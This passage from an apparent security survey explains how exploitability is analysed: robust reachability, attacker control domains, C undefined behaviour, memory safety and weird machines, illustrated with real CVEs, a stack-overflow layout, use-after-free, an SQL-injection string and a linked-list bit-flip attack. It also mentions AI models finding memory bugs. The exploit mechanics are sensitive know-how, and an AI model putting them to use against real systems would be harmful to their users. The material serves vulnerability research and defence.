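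∃a ∃x: the inputs (a, x) trigger the bug.

It is robustly reachable if

∃a ∀x: the inputs (a, x) trigger the bug.

In the first formula, the attacker chooses the random numbers as well as the input, while in the second, the attacker must choose an input that works whatever the random numbers are.

Take an invented server that reads one byte a, from 0 to 255, out of a stranger's message. When it started, it also picked a secret byte x at random. It has three bugs:

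- Bug 1 crashes the server when a = 200. The stranger sends 200 and succeeds for all 256 values of x, so the bug is robustly reachable.
- Bug 2 crashes it when a = x. Whatever the stranger sends matches only one value of x in 256, so the bug is reachable but not robustly.
- Bug 3 crashes it when a > x. Sending 255 works for every x except 255 itself, and that one exception means the bug isn't robustly reachable either.

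A sensible maintainer would treat bug 3 much like bug 1, but the definition puts it with bug 2. Girol, Lacombe and Bardin, in *Quantitative Robustness for Vulnerability Assessment*, therefore measure the largest share of uncontrolled inputs for which a single choice of a works:

q = maxₐ (number of x for which (a, x) triggers the bug) / (number of possible x)

The three bugs score 1, 1/256 and 255/256. On a set of 48 test problems, a tool that checked whether q exceeded 20% answered 47 correctly and ran out of time on one. The best all-or-nothing version answered 40 correctly and missed six bugs that were reproducible enough to count. *Inference of Robust Reachability Constraints* describes a different approach, in which a tool works out a condition on the uncontrolled inputs that guarantees success. For bug 3, that condition would be x ≠ 255.

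The order of the two quantifiers also matters. For every x, setting a = x triggers bug 2, so an attacker who learns the secret byte before sending the message always succeeds. The formula for this attacker is ∀x ∃a, which is easier to satisfy than ∃a ∀x. A leaked kernel address can make another bug reliably exploitable in the same way. Girol and colleagues deliberately exclude attackers who read a program's output before choosing their next input, because the extra quantifiers make automatic proof much harder.

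### What happened with real vulnerabilities

Girol and colleagues built their definition into a symbolic execution engine, which runs a program with symbols in place of its inputs, records the conditions for taking each path, and uses an automatic solver to check whether any inputs satisfy them. The researchers tried it on five known vulnerabilities.

The most instructive example was CVE-2019-15900, a bug in doas, a utility that lets chosen users run commands with higher privileges. When doas failed to read a user ID from its configuration file, it could use whatever value was already in the memory meant for that ID. Ordinary symbolic execution found that an attacker could gain root access if one memory address happened to contain the attacker's group ID and the program's stack (its working memory for function calls) began at one particular address, which nobody can arrange. The researchers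 then marked the configuration file as controlled and the initial memory as uncontrolled, and the tool found a more worrying case in under ten seconds. If the file denies access to the attacker in one line and grants it to a nonexistent user in the next, the attacker reliably gets root access. The same happened with "wwww", a plausible typing mistake, and with every two-letter lowercase name.

In this case, the person who holds the controlled input is an administrator making a slip, and the attacker only benefits from it.

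CVE-2019-20839 is a bug in the remote-desktop library libvncserver, which copies an attacker's text into a 108-byte buffer without checking its length. A compiler defence guards against such overflows with a canary, a random value that the program checks for changes before it leaves a function. Ordinary reachability analysis reported a successful attack, but the attack required the canary to have one specific value and several other conditions to hold. The robust tool found an exploit in about 15 minutes when the canary was marked as controlled by the attacker, but ran for 24 hours without proving anything either way when it was marked as uncontrolled. Girol and colleagues think this contrast suggests that the canary gives real protection. The timeout is weak evidence for that, but results from the later quantitative tool support it, since no single path worked for as much as 20% of the uncontrolled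 inputs with the canary in place.

The tool finished quickly on the remaining three. In U-Boot, a program that starts embedded devices, it took about two minutes to prove that a malicious network packet can always cause a copy of more than four gigabytes (CVE-2019-14192). It took less than a second to show that a packet can trap the networking library Mongoose in an endless loop (CVE-2019-19307). It took 17 seconds on a simplified version of CVE-2015-8370, a bug in the GRUB boot loader that people could trigger by pressing backspace 28 times at the password prompt.

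On a larger set of 46 problems, ordinary symbolic execution judged 30 correctly and raised false alarms on the other 16. The best robust version judged 44 correctly and raised no false alarms. Many of the 46 were small programs written for testing, though. In real code, the false alarms came only from the known vulnerabilities, probably because correct programs behave the same regardless of their memory layout or random values.

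### Which values can the attacker produce?

Knowing that an attacker can trigger a bug doesn't reveal how much choice the attacker has once it happens. Lacombe and Bardin define the domain of control of a variable v at a place l in the program as the set of values v can have there:

D(v, l) = {e : some input makes v equal to e at l}

An attacker has weak control of v if this set has at least two members, and strong control if it includes every value that v's type allows.

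Suppose the length in the 16-byte routine is a single byte, and the attacker supplies another byte, a. If the program sets the length to a, the domain is 0 to 255 and the attacker has strong control. If it sets the length to 20 plus the remainder of a divided by 4, the domain is {20, 21, 22, 23}, so control is weak, although all four lengths overflow the buffer. If it sets the length to 40 plus a minus a, the domain is {40}. A simple taint tool would still tag that length, but the attacker cannot change it.

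Even these definitions don't always separate more dangerous bugs from less dangerous ones. Lacombe and Bardin wrote a program with a 256-byte buffer and two ways to overflow it. In the first, a subtraction wraps below zero and gives a length from 2⁶⁴ − 40 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. In the second, the program uses a length it never set, which the attacker can make anything from 257 to 296. Both lengths are tainted and weakly controlled, and each has 40 possible values. But the second overflow is far more useful to an attacker because it overwrites at most 40 bytes past the buffer with data the attacker chose, while in the first the program always crashes trying to write roughly 18 quintillion bytes.

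A count of the possible values can't separate the two, so Lacombe and Bardin give each value a weight w(e) for how dangerous it is and calculate

W = (sum of w(e) over the domain of control) / (sum of w(e) over all values of the type).

For overflows, the weights are proportional to 1/e, where e is the number of bytes past the end of the buffer, so short overflows count for more. With these weights, the enormous overflow scores almost 0 and the short one about 0.084.

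To calculate this for a real program, they need the domain in a simple form. Their tool follows a single run that triggers the bug and collects the conditions its path imposes on the input. A solver then finds the smallest and largest possible values of the variable and looks for an impossible value between them. If there is one, the tool splits the range there and repeats the process on each part. For a domain of {3, 4, 5, 9}, it would shrink 0–255 to 3–9, find that 7 is impossible, and end up with the ranges 3–5 and 9. Following only one path makes the analysis fast, but the tool can miss values that the attacker could produce through another path.

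Two U-Boot flaws show the difference this makes. CVE-2019-14192, from the earlier study, and CVE-2022-30552 both let an attacker write outside a buffer. Unlike the 2019 flaw, the 2022 flaw allows only very large writes. A score based on counting values barely separates them, at 15.97 and 15.6, whereas the weighted scores are 15.97 and 0.51. Lacombe and Bardin call their method the only one that can tell the two apart, but this is true only among the measures of control they compared, as the CVSS severity scores also differed, at 9.8 and 5.5.

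CVSS did less well with a third U-Boot flaw, CVE-2022-30790. Its discoverers believed an attacker could use it to write anywhere in memory, and it scored 7.8. The tool found that its main write had the same domains of control as CVE-2022-30552. Lacombe and Bardin then reread the code and found checks that the earlier analysts must have missed.

The weighted scores put all 15 vulnerabilities in the same class (low, medium or high) as a manual analysis did. Plain counting matched the manual analysis for 7 of the 15, and CVSS matched it for 6 of the 12 that had CVSS scores. The perfect match is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because Lacombe and Bardin did the manual analysis themselves and also chose the weights.

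### Is attacker control only a quantifier?

The formulas contain no security terms and can be understood without any knowledge of hacking. This suggests that a good enough understanding of programs already includes an understanding of attacker control.

Girol and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view, because they also use robust reachability where there is no attacker. They applied it to a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. They marked the test's number as controlled and the program's unpredictable behaviour as uncontrolled, and the tool found that the test always passes when the number is 2. They also suggest reversing the threat model by treating an administrator's configuration as the controlled input and asking whether some configuration stays safe whatever attackers send.

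Worst-case thinking isn't unique to security either. A correct program does what it should on every input it is supposed to accept, including rare ones, and programmers who write proofs routinely reason about all inputs at once. The researcher who re-examined FFmpeg describes a frame with that many slices as bizarre but legal under the format's specification. If so, the decoder had an ordinary correctness bug, and anyone who checked it against the full specification could have found it.

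The OpenBSD case fits this view less well, because the acknowledgement that caused the crash was invalid. Whether a program must survive invalid input depends on who might send it. Linux's developers excuse most drivers that fail on invalid data from a device, but no sensible developer would excuse a network stack that crashes when a stranger breaks the TCP specification. This difference comes from the threat model, not from any quantifier.

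The main objection to the formula is that it has no meaning until someone specifies which inputs are a and which are x. Like the 16-byte routine, bug 1 in the invented server allows an attack only if a stranger supplies the input. The libvncserver result changed because the researchers moved one value from x to a.

Labelling the inputs often takes little specialised knowledge. For U-Boot, Girol and colleagues treated the network packet as controlled, the victim's address as fixed, and almost everything else as uncontrolled, much as any network programmer would. Carlini and colleagues' prompt to Mythos Preview amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability, so the model had to identify which inputs an attacker could control. They had also asked Claude to rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. A file that parses raw data from the internet might rank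 highest and one that only defines constants lowest, and telling those two apart takes little more than knowing where the data comes from.

Other labels require more knowledge. To treat a canary as uncontrolled, an analyst has to know that it is random and that the attacker hasn't learned it through another leak. To choose the weights for a domain of control, the analyst needs some idea of what attackers can do with each value. Part of that is ordinary knowledge of the machine. For example, 64-bit Linux programs can't use an address whose top two bytes aren't zero. CVE-2021-26567 lets an attacker overwrite an address with a huge number of values, but they come from text that can't contain zero bytes, so none of them is usable and the weighted score is 0. Preferring short overflows to long ones takes something closer to a security specialist's knowledge, and Lacombe and Bardin accept that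 their method still needs an expert to choose suitable weights.

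## Why are memory errors treated as security problems by default?

Security teams often treat a memory error as a vulnerability before any expert has judged how dangerous it is. They do this mainly because, after a memory error, nobody can tell from the source code what the program will do next.

### What the C standard leaves open

Programmers write most operating systems and web browsers in C and its descendant C++. The document that defines C, the C standard, uses the term undefined behaviour for the result of a faulty operation or faulty data "for which this document imposes no requirements". Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the committee that maintains the standard, explains the idea with an array of five numbers:

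```
int a[5];
a[x] = 0;
```

The valid positions are 0 to 4. If x is 42, the language could have required the program to stop, report an error or enlarge the array. But the program would then have to keep track of the array's size and compare x with it at every access. C's designers wanted a small, fast language, so they left this check out, and the standard can't prescribe a response to a mistake that nothing detects. It therefore allows the program to crash, carry on as if nothing had happened, or do something else. The standard is much stricter about some other operations. It lets each compiler choose a behaviour for them, but the compiler's makers must document the choice and keep to it.

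According to Svoboda, the committee's study group holds that the standard's requirements lapse only once a run reaches an undefined operation, so a program that contains `a[x] = 0` isn't faulty merely because x could be 42. The 16-byte routine, which copies as many bytes as its input specifies, therefore has defined behavior when the length is 12 but not when it is 40. An outsider who supplies the length can control whether the standard still constrains what the program does.

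### Byte 17 and after

What happens in practice depends on what lies next to the buffer. Here is one possible layout, with invented addresses, before and after the routine copies 40 bytes:

| Addresses | What the program keeps there | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1015 | the buffer | input bytes 1–16 |
| 1016–1019 | `is_admin`, currently 0 | input bytes 17–20 |
| 1020–1023 | nothing | input bytes 21–24 |
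| 1024–1031 | the return address | input bytes 25–32 |
| 1032–1039 | data of the function that called this one | input bytes 33–40 |

The variable `is_admin` records whether the current user is an administrator. If any of bytes 17 to 20 isn't zero, the next line that tests it will treat a stranger as an administrator, even though no line of the source code gave it a new value. The return address is where the processor continues when the routine finishes, so the processor will jump to whatever address bytes 25 to 32 contain unless a defence such as a canary stops the program first. A different compiler might have put unused space after the buffer, and then the same bug could go unnoticed for years.

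Piessens distinguishes four kinds of attack by what an invalid memory access reads or changes. An invalid write can change the program's compiled instructions, redirect the processor by overwriting something like the return address, or alter ordinary data such as `is_admin`. An invalid read can reveal secrets, or memory addresses that help with a further attack. These attacks are possible because many systems keep a program's data in the same address space as its instructions and its record of which function called which.

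A length check would fix the overflow, but it wouldn't prevent the other main kind of memory error, use after free. Suppose a server reserves a 16-byte buffer for each connection:

1. The server asks for 16 bytes, receives addresses 2000 to 2015, and stores the number 2000 in a pointer p.
2. The connection closes and the server frees the block, but p still contains 2000.
3. Another part of the server asks for 16 bytes to hold a different user's permissions, and receives 2000 to 2015 again.
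4. A late message for the closed connection arrives, and the server copies 12 bytes to the address in p.

Twelve bytes fit into 16, so the check passes, and the message overwrites the other user's permissions. Programmers call p a dangling pointer.

An ordinary bug is easier to contain than a memory error. If a program charges a fee of 2 instead of 1, a reviewer can follow the wrong fee through the code and list everything it affects. After a stray write to memory, nobody can make such a list from the source code. A rule such as "only administrators can delete accounts" depends on variables and checks elsewhere in memory, and the write may have changed any of them. Piessens therefore expects a memory error to break almost any security objective, including those unrelated to the faulty routine.

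### Compilers that delete safety checks

Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, can optimize code as if undefined behaviour never happens, which often makes the code faster. When undefined behaviour does happen, the result may differ from what the hardware would naturally do, even though many programmers expect the two to match.

Svoboda's example is the line `x = (x * 4) / 4`. If x is an unsigned 32-bit number, one that can't be negative, C requires oversized results to wrap around, so multiplying 2,000,000,000 by 4 gives 3,705,032,704, and dividing that by 4 gives 926,258,176. If x is signed, overflow is undefined, so the compiler may assume it doesn't occur, cancel the two operations and leave x unchanged, which most programmers would welcome.

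The same assumption helped open a hole in the Linux kernel in 2009. The code was in the TUN driver, which provides virtual network devices, and in slightly simplified form it read:

```
sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

Here `tun` is a pointer to a record. The first line reads a field of that record, and the next two return an error if the pointer is null. The programmer had put the read before the check. Reading through a null pointer is undefined in C, and this was enough for the compiler gcc to delete the check. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2016), in *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection*, express the logic as two conditions. The program reaches the `return` only if tun is null, and the first line is defined only if tun isn't null:

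tun = 0 and tun ≠ 0

No value satisfies both, so the compiler may treat the `return` as code that never runs.

With the check in place, the misplaced line would have been a minor bug. A read at address zero normally makes the hardware stop the program, because no memory is available there. But Corbet (2009) explains in *Null pointers, one month later* that a Linux application could ask for memory at address zero, and that the kernel can still access an application's memory while working on its behalf. An attacker could therefore put a forged record at address zero. The misplaced line would read it without crashing, and the kernel would then write to an address that depended on the forged record. Linux had a setting to block ordinary users from using the lowest addresses, but on many systems they could bypass it.

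According to NIST's *CVE-2009-1897 Detail*, the flaw let local users gain privileges on kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 if the kernel was built without a gcc option that preserves such checks. Few people were running those versions, and the kernel's developers then added the option to their normal build.

Wang and colleagues built a tool called STACK to find out how common such code was. STACK simplifies a program twice, first under the rules that many programmers believe C has, where numbers wrap round and a null pointer is simply address zero, and then under C's actual rules. If code can be removed only under the actual rules, the programmer probably meant it to do something and misunderstood the language. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (2013), the original version of the study, reported 160 new bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, and the 2016 version reports 161. STACK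 also gave at least one warning for 3,471 (40%) of the 8,575 packages with C or C++ code in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. A warning is weaker evidence than a confirmed bug, and even a confirmed bug of this kind may be harmless.

One of the patterns Wang and colleagues found could easily turn up in a repaired version of the 16-byte routine. A careful programmer might worry that adding a huge length to the buffer's address would wrap past the top of memory and produce a low address that passes the length check. To prevent this, the programmer might add a second test for whether `buffer + length` is smaller than `buffer`. But C leaves pointer overflow undefined, so gcc treats the test as always false and removes it. The researchers found similar tests in Chromium, the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter. They also tried six fragile checks on 12 compilers. A gcc version from 2001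 deleted one of the six, and several compilers deleted checks even at the setting that should turn optimisation off.

Compiler writers reply that the standard permits all this and that programmers should fix their broken code. Wang and colleagues partly blame the compilers, which could generate efficient overflow checks instead of discarding the ones programmers wrote. According to Svoboda, the standard lets a compiler remove a silent check before an out-of-bounds write, but not a check that prints an error message, because the message would appear before any undefined behavior occurred.

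### A limit on what code can reach

Memory-safe languages prevent errors like these, but a list of forbidden errors is a poor definition of memory safety. In *The Meaning of Memory Safety*, Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce (2017) point out that programmers disagree about which errors belong on the list. They also think the error itself matters less for security than the unpredictable behaviour that follows it. A Java program can try to read past the end of an array too, but Java responds with a predictable error.

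One definition of memory safety is based on what a programmer can rely on. Suppose a program contains a JPEG decoder and, somewhere else, an object that represents a window on the screen. If the decoder has no variable or chain of pointers that leads to the window, then in a memory-safe language the decoder can't change the window, however badly it is written. A programmer can rely on this without reading the decoder's code.

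To put this formally, let r be all the memory that a piece of code c can reach, and let u be the rest. If c finishes normally, then

run(c, r + u) = r′ + u

where r′ is the same whatever u contains (apart from the internal labels of newly reserved blocks). If c stops with an error or runs for ever, it does so whatever u contains. This is noninterference, the property that the bank program lacked when its fee revealed a secret balance, with unreachable memory in the role of the secret. The equation adds a guarantee of integrity, because u comes out exactly as it went in.

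The copying routine has no pointer to `is_admin`, so that variable belongs to u, and the overflow breaks the guarantee by changing the variable's value. Heartbleed broke the secrecy half of the guarantee by leaking data from unrelated memory. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues suggest that the bug may have survived for years because the faulty code handled an innocuous array, and a programmer could easily have believed that the code had no access to secrets.

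The proof covers a small model language in which a pointer consists of a label for a block of memory and a position within that block. Writing to position 16 of a 16-byte block, one past the end, stops the program. Arithmetic changes only the position, so no calculation can turn a pointer to the buffer into a pointer to `is_admin`. A new block never gets a label that an old pointer still has, so a dangling pointer can't be used to reach the new block.

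No real language meets this standard completely. Memory can run out, and a failed request for memory gives the code that made it information about the rest of the program. If a language lets programs convert pointers into numbers, memory that the code can't reach can still influence what the code does, though the code can't change that memory. Most memory-safe languages also let programmers switch the protection off. Carlini and colleagues describe a memory error that Claude Mythos Preview found in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps different customers' virtual machines apart on shared hardware. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but such a program has to handle raw addresses somewhere, and in one of those places a malicious customer could write outside the permitted memory.

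### How many vulnerabilities are memory errors?

For years, the usual estimate was that memory errors made up about 70% of vulnerabilities. Microsoft (2019) gave that figure for the vulnerabilities to which it assigned CVE numbers each year, and TechRadar's *Google turns to Rust to remedy Android vulnerabilities* reported a similar share of high-severity vulnerabilities in Android. More recent figures are lower. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. At Microsoft, the share fell from about 70% in 2016 to 50% in more recent studies, according to CPO Magazine's summary of a 2025 guide from two US security agencies.

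The number of memory errors in Android also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't fall only because other vulnerabilities became more common. Google attributes the drop to writing new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, against roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single bug in about five million lines, and people have had much longer to find bugs in the older code, but the gap is far too large to be explained by these weaknesses.

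These shares are partly circular as evidence that memory errors deserve special treatment, because they are based on bugs already classed as vulnerabilities, and people class memory errors that way by default. Data on real attacks avoid this problem because they reflect which bugs attackers use, however maintainers classify them. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* cites Google data, from the same US guide, in which three-quarters of the exploits seen in actual use relied on memory errors.

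### A test that knows nothing about attackers

A person can learn to recognise a memory error without reading about attacks. An appendix to the C standard lists more than 200 kinds of undefined behaviour, and Wang and colleagues reduce several common ones to short conditions. For example, an access to a[x] is undefined if x is negative or at least as large as the array's size. Using a pointer q after p has been freed is undefined if both point to the same object. Hathhorn, Ellison and Rosu (2015) built a checker for undefined behaviour from a formal description of C.

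Programmers more often use a sanitizer, a tool that runs a program with extra checks and stops it at the first forbidden operation. The best known, AddressSanitizer, adds a check to each memory access, surrounds every buffer with a forbidden zone, and keeps freed blocks out of use for a while. If the 16-byte routine receives a length of 40, byte 17 falls in the forbidden zone, so the tool stops the program and reports the faulty line. The report is the same whether the input came from the user's own settings file or from a stranger on the network.

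A sanitizer checks a program only as it runs, so someone must still find an input that triggers the error. It can also miss a write that skips the forbidden zone around a block and lands in another valid block. But when it does report an invalid access, the error is hard to dispute.

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors when they tested Mythos Preview partly because these errors are easy to verify. They write that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from hallucinations. When they sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, every one proved to be real. Their other reasons were that critical software is written largely in C and C++, that the easy bugs in it are mostly gone, and that their team had experience with this kind of flaw.

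This is strong evidence that the model could find real memory errors. It is much weaker evidence that the model could tell which errors mattered for security, because a sanitizer can't check that. It also provides little evidence of how the model would do on kinds of vulnerability that have no comparable tool.

The TUN flaw shows that knowing C is not always enough to recognize a security problem. A careful reader can see that the null check comes too late, and one who knows C can predict that a compiler may delete it. But Corbet notes that C programmers normally expect a null pointer to cause a crash. To see that an attacker could gain control instead, a reader had to know that Linux let applications use address zero. A kernel programmer might well know this fact about the operating system, but its importance is much clearer to somebody who is thinking about attacks.

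### Harmless memory errors

Treating memory errors as security problems by default produces false alarms. The FFmpeg flaw corrupts memory, but the people who found it doubt that it would be easy to exploit. Programmers can even add harmless memory errors on purpose. Other code looks suspicious but can never fail. In a comment on Corbet's article, a reader discussed an analysis tool that had flagged places where the kernel used a pointer before checking it for null. The reader pointed out that such a warning doesn't show whether the pointer can ever be null there. If it can't, the check is merely redundant.

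Google assigned a CVE number, CVE-2025-48530, even to a harmless memory error in its own Rust code, to make sure the patch got priority. Vander Stoep describes the error as a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, in a part where the programmers had switched off some of Rust's protection. Android's memory allocator puts guard pages, areas that no program may access, around large blocks of memory, so the overflow always hit a guard page and crashed the program before it could corrupt anything. Google also found the bug before any public release.

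That was probably sensible, because some Android devices use a different allocator, and on those the same overflow might have been exploitable. Fixing a harmless memory error usually takes less work than proving it harmless on every system where the code might run.

### When the code does exactly what it was written to do

A program without any memory errors can still have many vulnerabilities. Piessens gives the example of a website that checks a password by pasting the user's name and password into a database command. A visitor who enters the name `John' --` turns the rest of the command, including the password test, into a comment that the database ignores. The website's code does nothing that its programming language leaves undefined. A reviewer can still recognise the mistake from the code alone, because hardly any program should let a visitor's text become part of a command.

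A missing permission check may leave even less to see. Piessens's social network also has a rule that only a user's friends may see the pictures that the user posts. Suppose its programmers write this function in Python, a memory-safe language:

```
def show_picture(viewer, picture_id):
    picture = pictures[picture_id]
    return picture.image
```

Ana posts picture 7. Ben is Ana's friend and Carl isn't. When Carl asks for picture 7, Python looks up the entry, reads its image and returns it, exactly as the language's manual specifies. No sanitizer has anything to report. The function can legitimately reach every picture, so the model language of Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues would allow this too. The programmers left out two lines before the `return`:

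```
    if viewer != picture.owner and viewer not in picture.owner.friends:
        raise PermissionError
```

An automatic test could catch the omission only if somebody had written the test to check that Carl does not receive picture 7. On a site for public photographs, the shorter function would be correct.

A reader might still be suspicious because the function receives a `viewer` and never uses it. Most people would also guess that a social network with friend lists is supposed to hide some things from strangers. They would be relying on knowledge of how people use such sites, which a sanitizer doesn't have.

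## What makes a flaw exploitable?

A missing permission check and a stray write to memory both make a program do something its developers didn't intend. To exploit either one, an attacker must use that behaviour to gain something the security policy forbids. Robust reachability covers whether an attacker can trigger a bug, but not what the attacker can do with the program afterwards.

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* offers a theory of that second stage. Exploit writers had known most of the ideas for years but rarely wrote them down. *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016), a set of slides on the same theory, lists some definitions then in use, including "I recognize an exploit when I see it" and "Magic".

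### The machine a programmer meant to build

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and inputs move it from one state to another. For example, a coin unlocks a turnstile, and a person walking through locks it again. Any program on a computer with limited memory is also a finite-state machine, though usually an enormous one.

Dullien starts from the intended machine, which does exactly what its makers want and so has no bugs by definition. Programmers don't have this machine. They have a general-purpose computer, and they write a program that makes the computer imitate the machine they want. The computer's own states then fall into three groups:

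- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step, for example when the program has written the first half of a record but not the second. Whatever input comes next, the program reaches a sane state before it outputs anything.
- A weird state is any other state. It has no meaning in terms of the intended machine.

Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but hardware faults and damaged disks can also cause them. A program usually can't detect that it is in a weird state, so it keeps applying operations written for sane states, which usually lead to another weird state. Dullien calls this accidental device a weird machine. Each message an attacker sends makes the program carry out some operation on the corrupted state, so the messages act as instructions, and choosing a series of them amounts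 to programming. Because nobody designed the weird machine, the attacker has to study it to learn what its instructions do.

In this theory, an exploit is a program for the weird machine. The attacker gets the target program into a suitable sane state, causes the move to a weird state, and then sends inputs that steer the weird machine until it breaks a security property.

### A server that keeps 5,000 secrets

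Dullien tests these definitions on a toy server that stores secrets under passwords. Each message to the server contains a password p and a secret s, both 32-bit numbers.

- If p is new, neither number is zero, and the server holds fewer than 5,000 pairs, it stores the pair.
- If p matches a stored password, the server outputs the secret stored with it and deletes that pair. (Someone who wants a secret back sends the password with any nonzero number.)
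- Otherwise the server outputs 0 as an error message.

The intended machine has one state for each possible collection of stored pairs.

The security property is roughly that nobody gets a secret without knowing or guessing its password. To make this exact, Dullien describes a game. An attacker writes a program that will exchange messages with the server. A defender then picks a password and a secret at random. The attacker's program sends some messages, the defender stores the pair, and the attacker's program sends some more. If n is the total number of messages that the attacker's program outputs, the property is

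P(the defender's secret appears among the server's outputs) ≤ n / 2³²

An attacker who sends a million messages may therefore succeed with a probability of at most about 0.023%, which is no better than guessing.

### One flipped bit

Dullien next lets the attacker stop the server once during the game, at any moment, and flip one bit of its memory, anywhere except in seven cells that stand for the processor's registers. Few real attackers have this much choice, but a design that withstands such an attacker will also withstand weaker ones. The attacker can flip the bit even if the server's code contains no mistakes.

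The first version of the server uses a flat array. It keeps the pairs side by side in 10,000 memory cells and searches them from the beginning each time. A flipped bit can have these effects:

| Effect of the flip | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| A stored password changes to another one | Nothing. Someone who knew the old password could have taken the secret out and stored it under the new one. Someone who didn't know the old password doesn't know the new one either. |
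| A stored secret changes to another one | Nothing, for much the same reason. |
| A stored password becomes zero | Nothing. The server treats the slot as empty. |
| A stored secret becomes zero | Nothing. The right password now produces a 0. |
| Two stored passwords become the same | Nothing. The server returns the first match, and the attacker still has to know the password. |
| An empty slot gains a password but no secret | Nothing. Anyone who sends that password receives a 0, and the slot is empty again. |

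The last three rows are weird states, because the intended server never holds two equal passwords or a secret of zero. The server behaves oddly for a while but then returns to a sane state without revealing anything.

Dullien's proof shows that an attacker who can't flip bits could obtain the same outputs with at most 10,000 extra messages, most of which temporarily fill other slots and empty them again. With the flip, the chance of success is therefore at most (n + 10,000)/2³². The extra 10,000 guesses are worth about one chance in 430,000. The proof relies on a list of possible flips that Dullien doesn't prove complete but expects readers to check against the program, which is 45 lines long. (The last row of the table comes from the slides.)

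The second version is faster because it uses linked lists. Each record takes up three cells, which hold a password, a secret and a link. The link is the number of the cell where the next record starts. If the attacker flips a bit that makes one link too large by 1, the link points to the second cell of a record. The server then reads that record's secret as a password, its link as a secret, and the password of the record stored after it as a link.

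If the attacker stored the misread record, the attacker knows the number that now serves as its password and can ask for that record. The server returns the supposed secret and deletes the record, writing a new link into the third cell, which actually holds the defender's password. This replaces a password the attacker could hardly have guessed with a number the attacker can work out in advance, so the attacker can retrieve the defender's secret with one more message. The attack works every time, however small n is.

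The server only compares or outputs the numbers stored in the array, which are all passwords or secrets, but it uses some of the numbers stored in the list to determine which cells to read and change next. The array also has very few weird states for an attacker to reach. Filling its 10,000 cells with random numbers would produce a legal collection of 5,000 pairs about 99.7% of the time, since only a repeated password or a zero could make the collection illegal. A random link in the list would lead to the start of a record about once in 860,000 tries.

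In both attacks, the processor runs only instructions that the programmers wrote, in an order they allowed. Attackers like to redirect the processor because ordinary machine code is much easier to program than a weird machine. Dullien argues that defenders who concentrate on preventing redirection can miss the other ways of breaking a security property.

### A wrong state is not yet a vulnerability

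The flat array is unexploitable only under the security property that Dullien chose. Suppose the attacker flips a bit of the defender's stored password. The attacker learns nothing, but the defender's password no longer matches, so the defender can't retrieve the secret. A company that stored its only copy of an encryption key there would surely call this a security failure. If the specification also required that the right password always retrieve the secret, the same flip would violate a security property, and the flat array would be exploitable too.

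Many malfunctions have no security implications, and a weird state alone doesn't show which ones do, so Dullien makes security properties part of the specification of the intended machine. A weird state shows only that the behaviour is wrong, which is the first of the four judgements that separate setting A from setting B.

Even the first judgement depends on what the programmers intended, as with the function that shows Ana's picture to Carl. Dullien admits that programmers often have no specification or a very incomplete one, so the theory identifies what an analyst has to know but doesn't provide it.

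The theory also handles bad designs awkwardly. The intended machine has no bugs by definition, so a program that faithfully implements a weak encryption scheme never enters a weird state, unless the intended machine is defined as what the designers hoped for rather than what they specified. Bojanova's scheme allows for bugs in a specification, so it fits this case better.

Correctness and resistance to exploitation are separate properties. Dullien's slides define a program as provably correct if its own code offers no path to a weird state. They define it as unexploitable if every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads back harmlessly to a sane one. The linked-list server could therefore be correct and still leak the secret after a single bit flip.

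### Why harmlessness is harder to prove

Let w be a weird state that the attacker can cause, and let i be a series of inputs that the attacker sends afterwards. A flaw is exploitable if

∃w ∃i: sending i from state w breaks a security property.

It is unexploitable if

∀w ∀i: sending i from state w breaks no security property.

A single working attack proves that a flaw is exploitable. For the linked list, Dullien only had to write down one series of messages. Proving that a flaw is not exploitable means covering every state the attacker can cause and everything the attacker might do next, so for the flat array Dullien had to sort all the bit flips into cases and show that none of them helps. That was manageable for 45 lines of code, but an operating system has millions of lines, and nobody knows how many weird states it has or how they are connected.

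Dullien compares a vulnerability to "an assembly language for a computer that has never been programmed before". An analyst who calls a flaw harmless is claiming that no program in that language does anything useful, without having a manual for the language. Experts have often got this wrong. Dullien cites flaws in the mail program Sendmail, the web server Apache, and memory chips in which bits flip at random. In each case, much of the security community was convinced that attackers couldn't make meaningful use of the corruption, and somebody later did.

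A failed attempt to write an exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The evidence gets stronger as more people try and fail, but it is never a proof like the one for the flat array.

### Linux bugs with the wrong label

Most bugs never get an analysis like Dullien's, and developers often have to judge them from a crash report. Syzbot, a service that has fuzzed the Linux kernel continuously since 2017, titles each report after the first symptom it detects, such as a read outside a block of memory, and then stops the run. Stopping there makes sense for repair, because later symptoms lie further from the cause, but it is a poor way to learn how much damage the bug can do.

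*SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that continues past a bug's first symptom and looks for worse ones. The paper classifies a bug as high-risk if it can write to memory it shouldn't, make the processor run code at an address taken from corrupted memory, or free a block of memory it shouldn't. All other effects are classified as low-risk, including invalid reads, kernel warnings and most crashes.

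The researchers collected 1,170 bugs that looked low-risk in syzbot's reports and came with a way to reproduce them. For bugs that already had a patch, their tool first tried variations of the original input. It then searched the nearby code for dangerous operations and used symbolic execution to check whether the kernel could reach them. It found high-risk effects in 183 of the bugs (nearly 16%), 173 of which allowed an invalid write.

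| First reported symptom | Bugs examined | High-risk after all |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid read | 287 | 137 (48%) |
| Warning, failed internal check or other crash | 883 | 46 (5%) |

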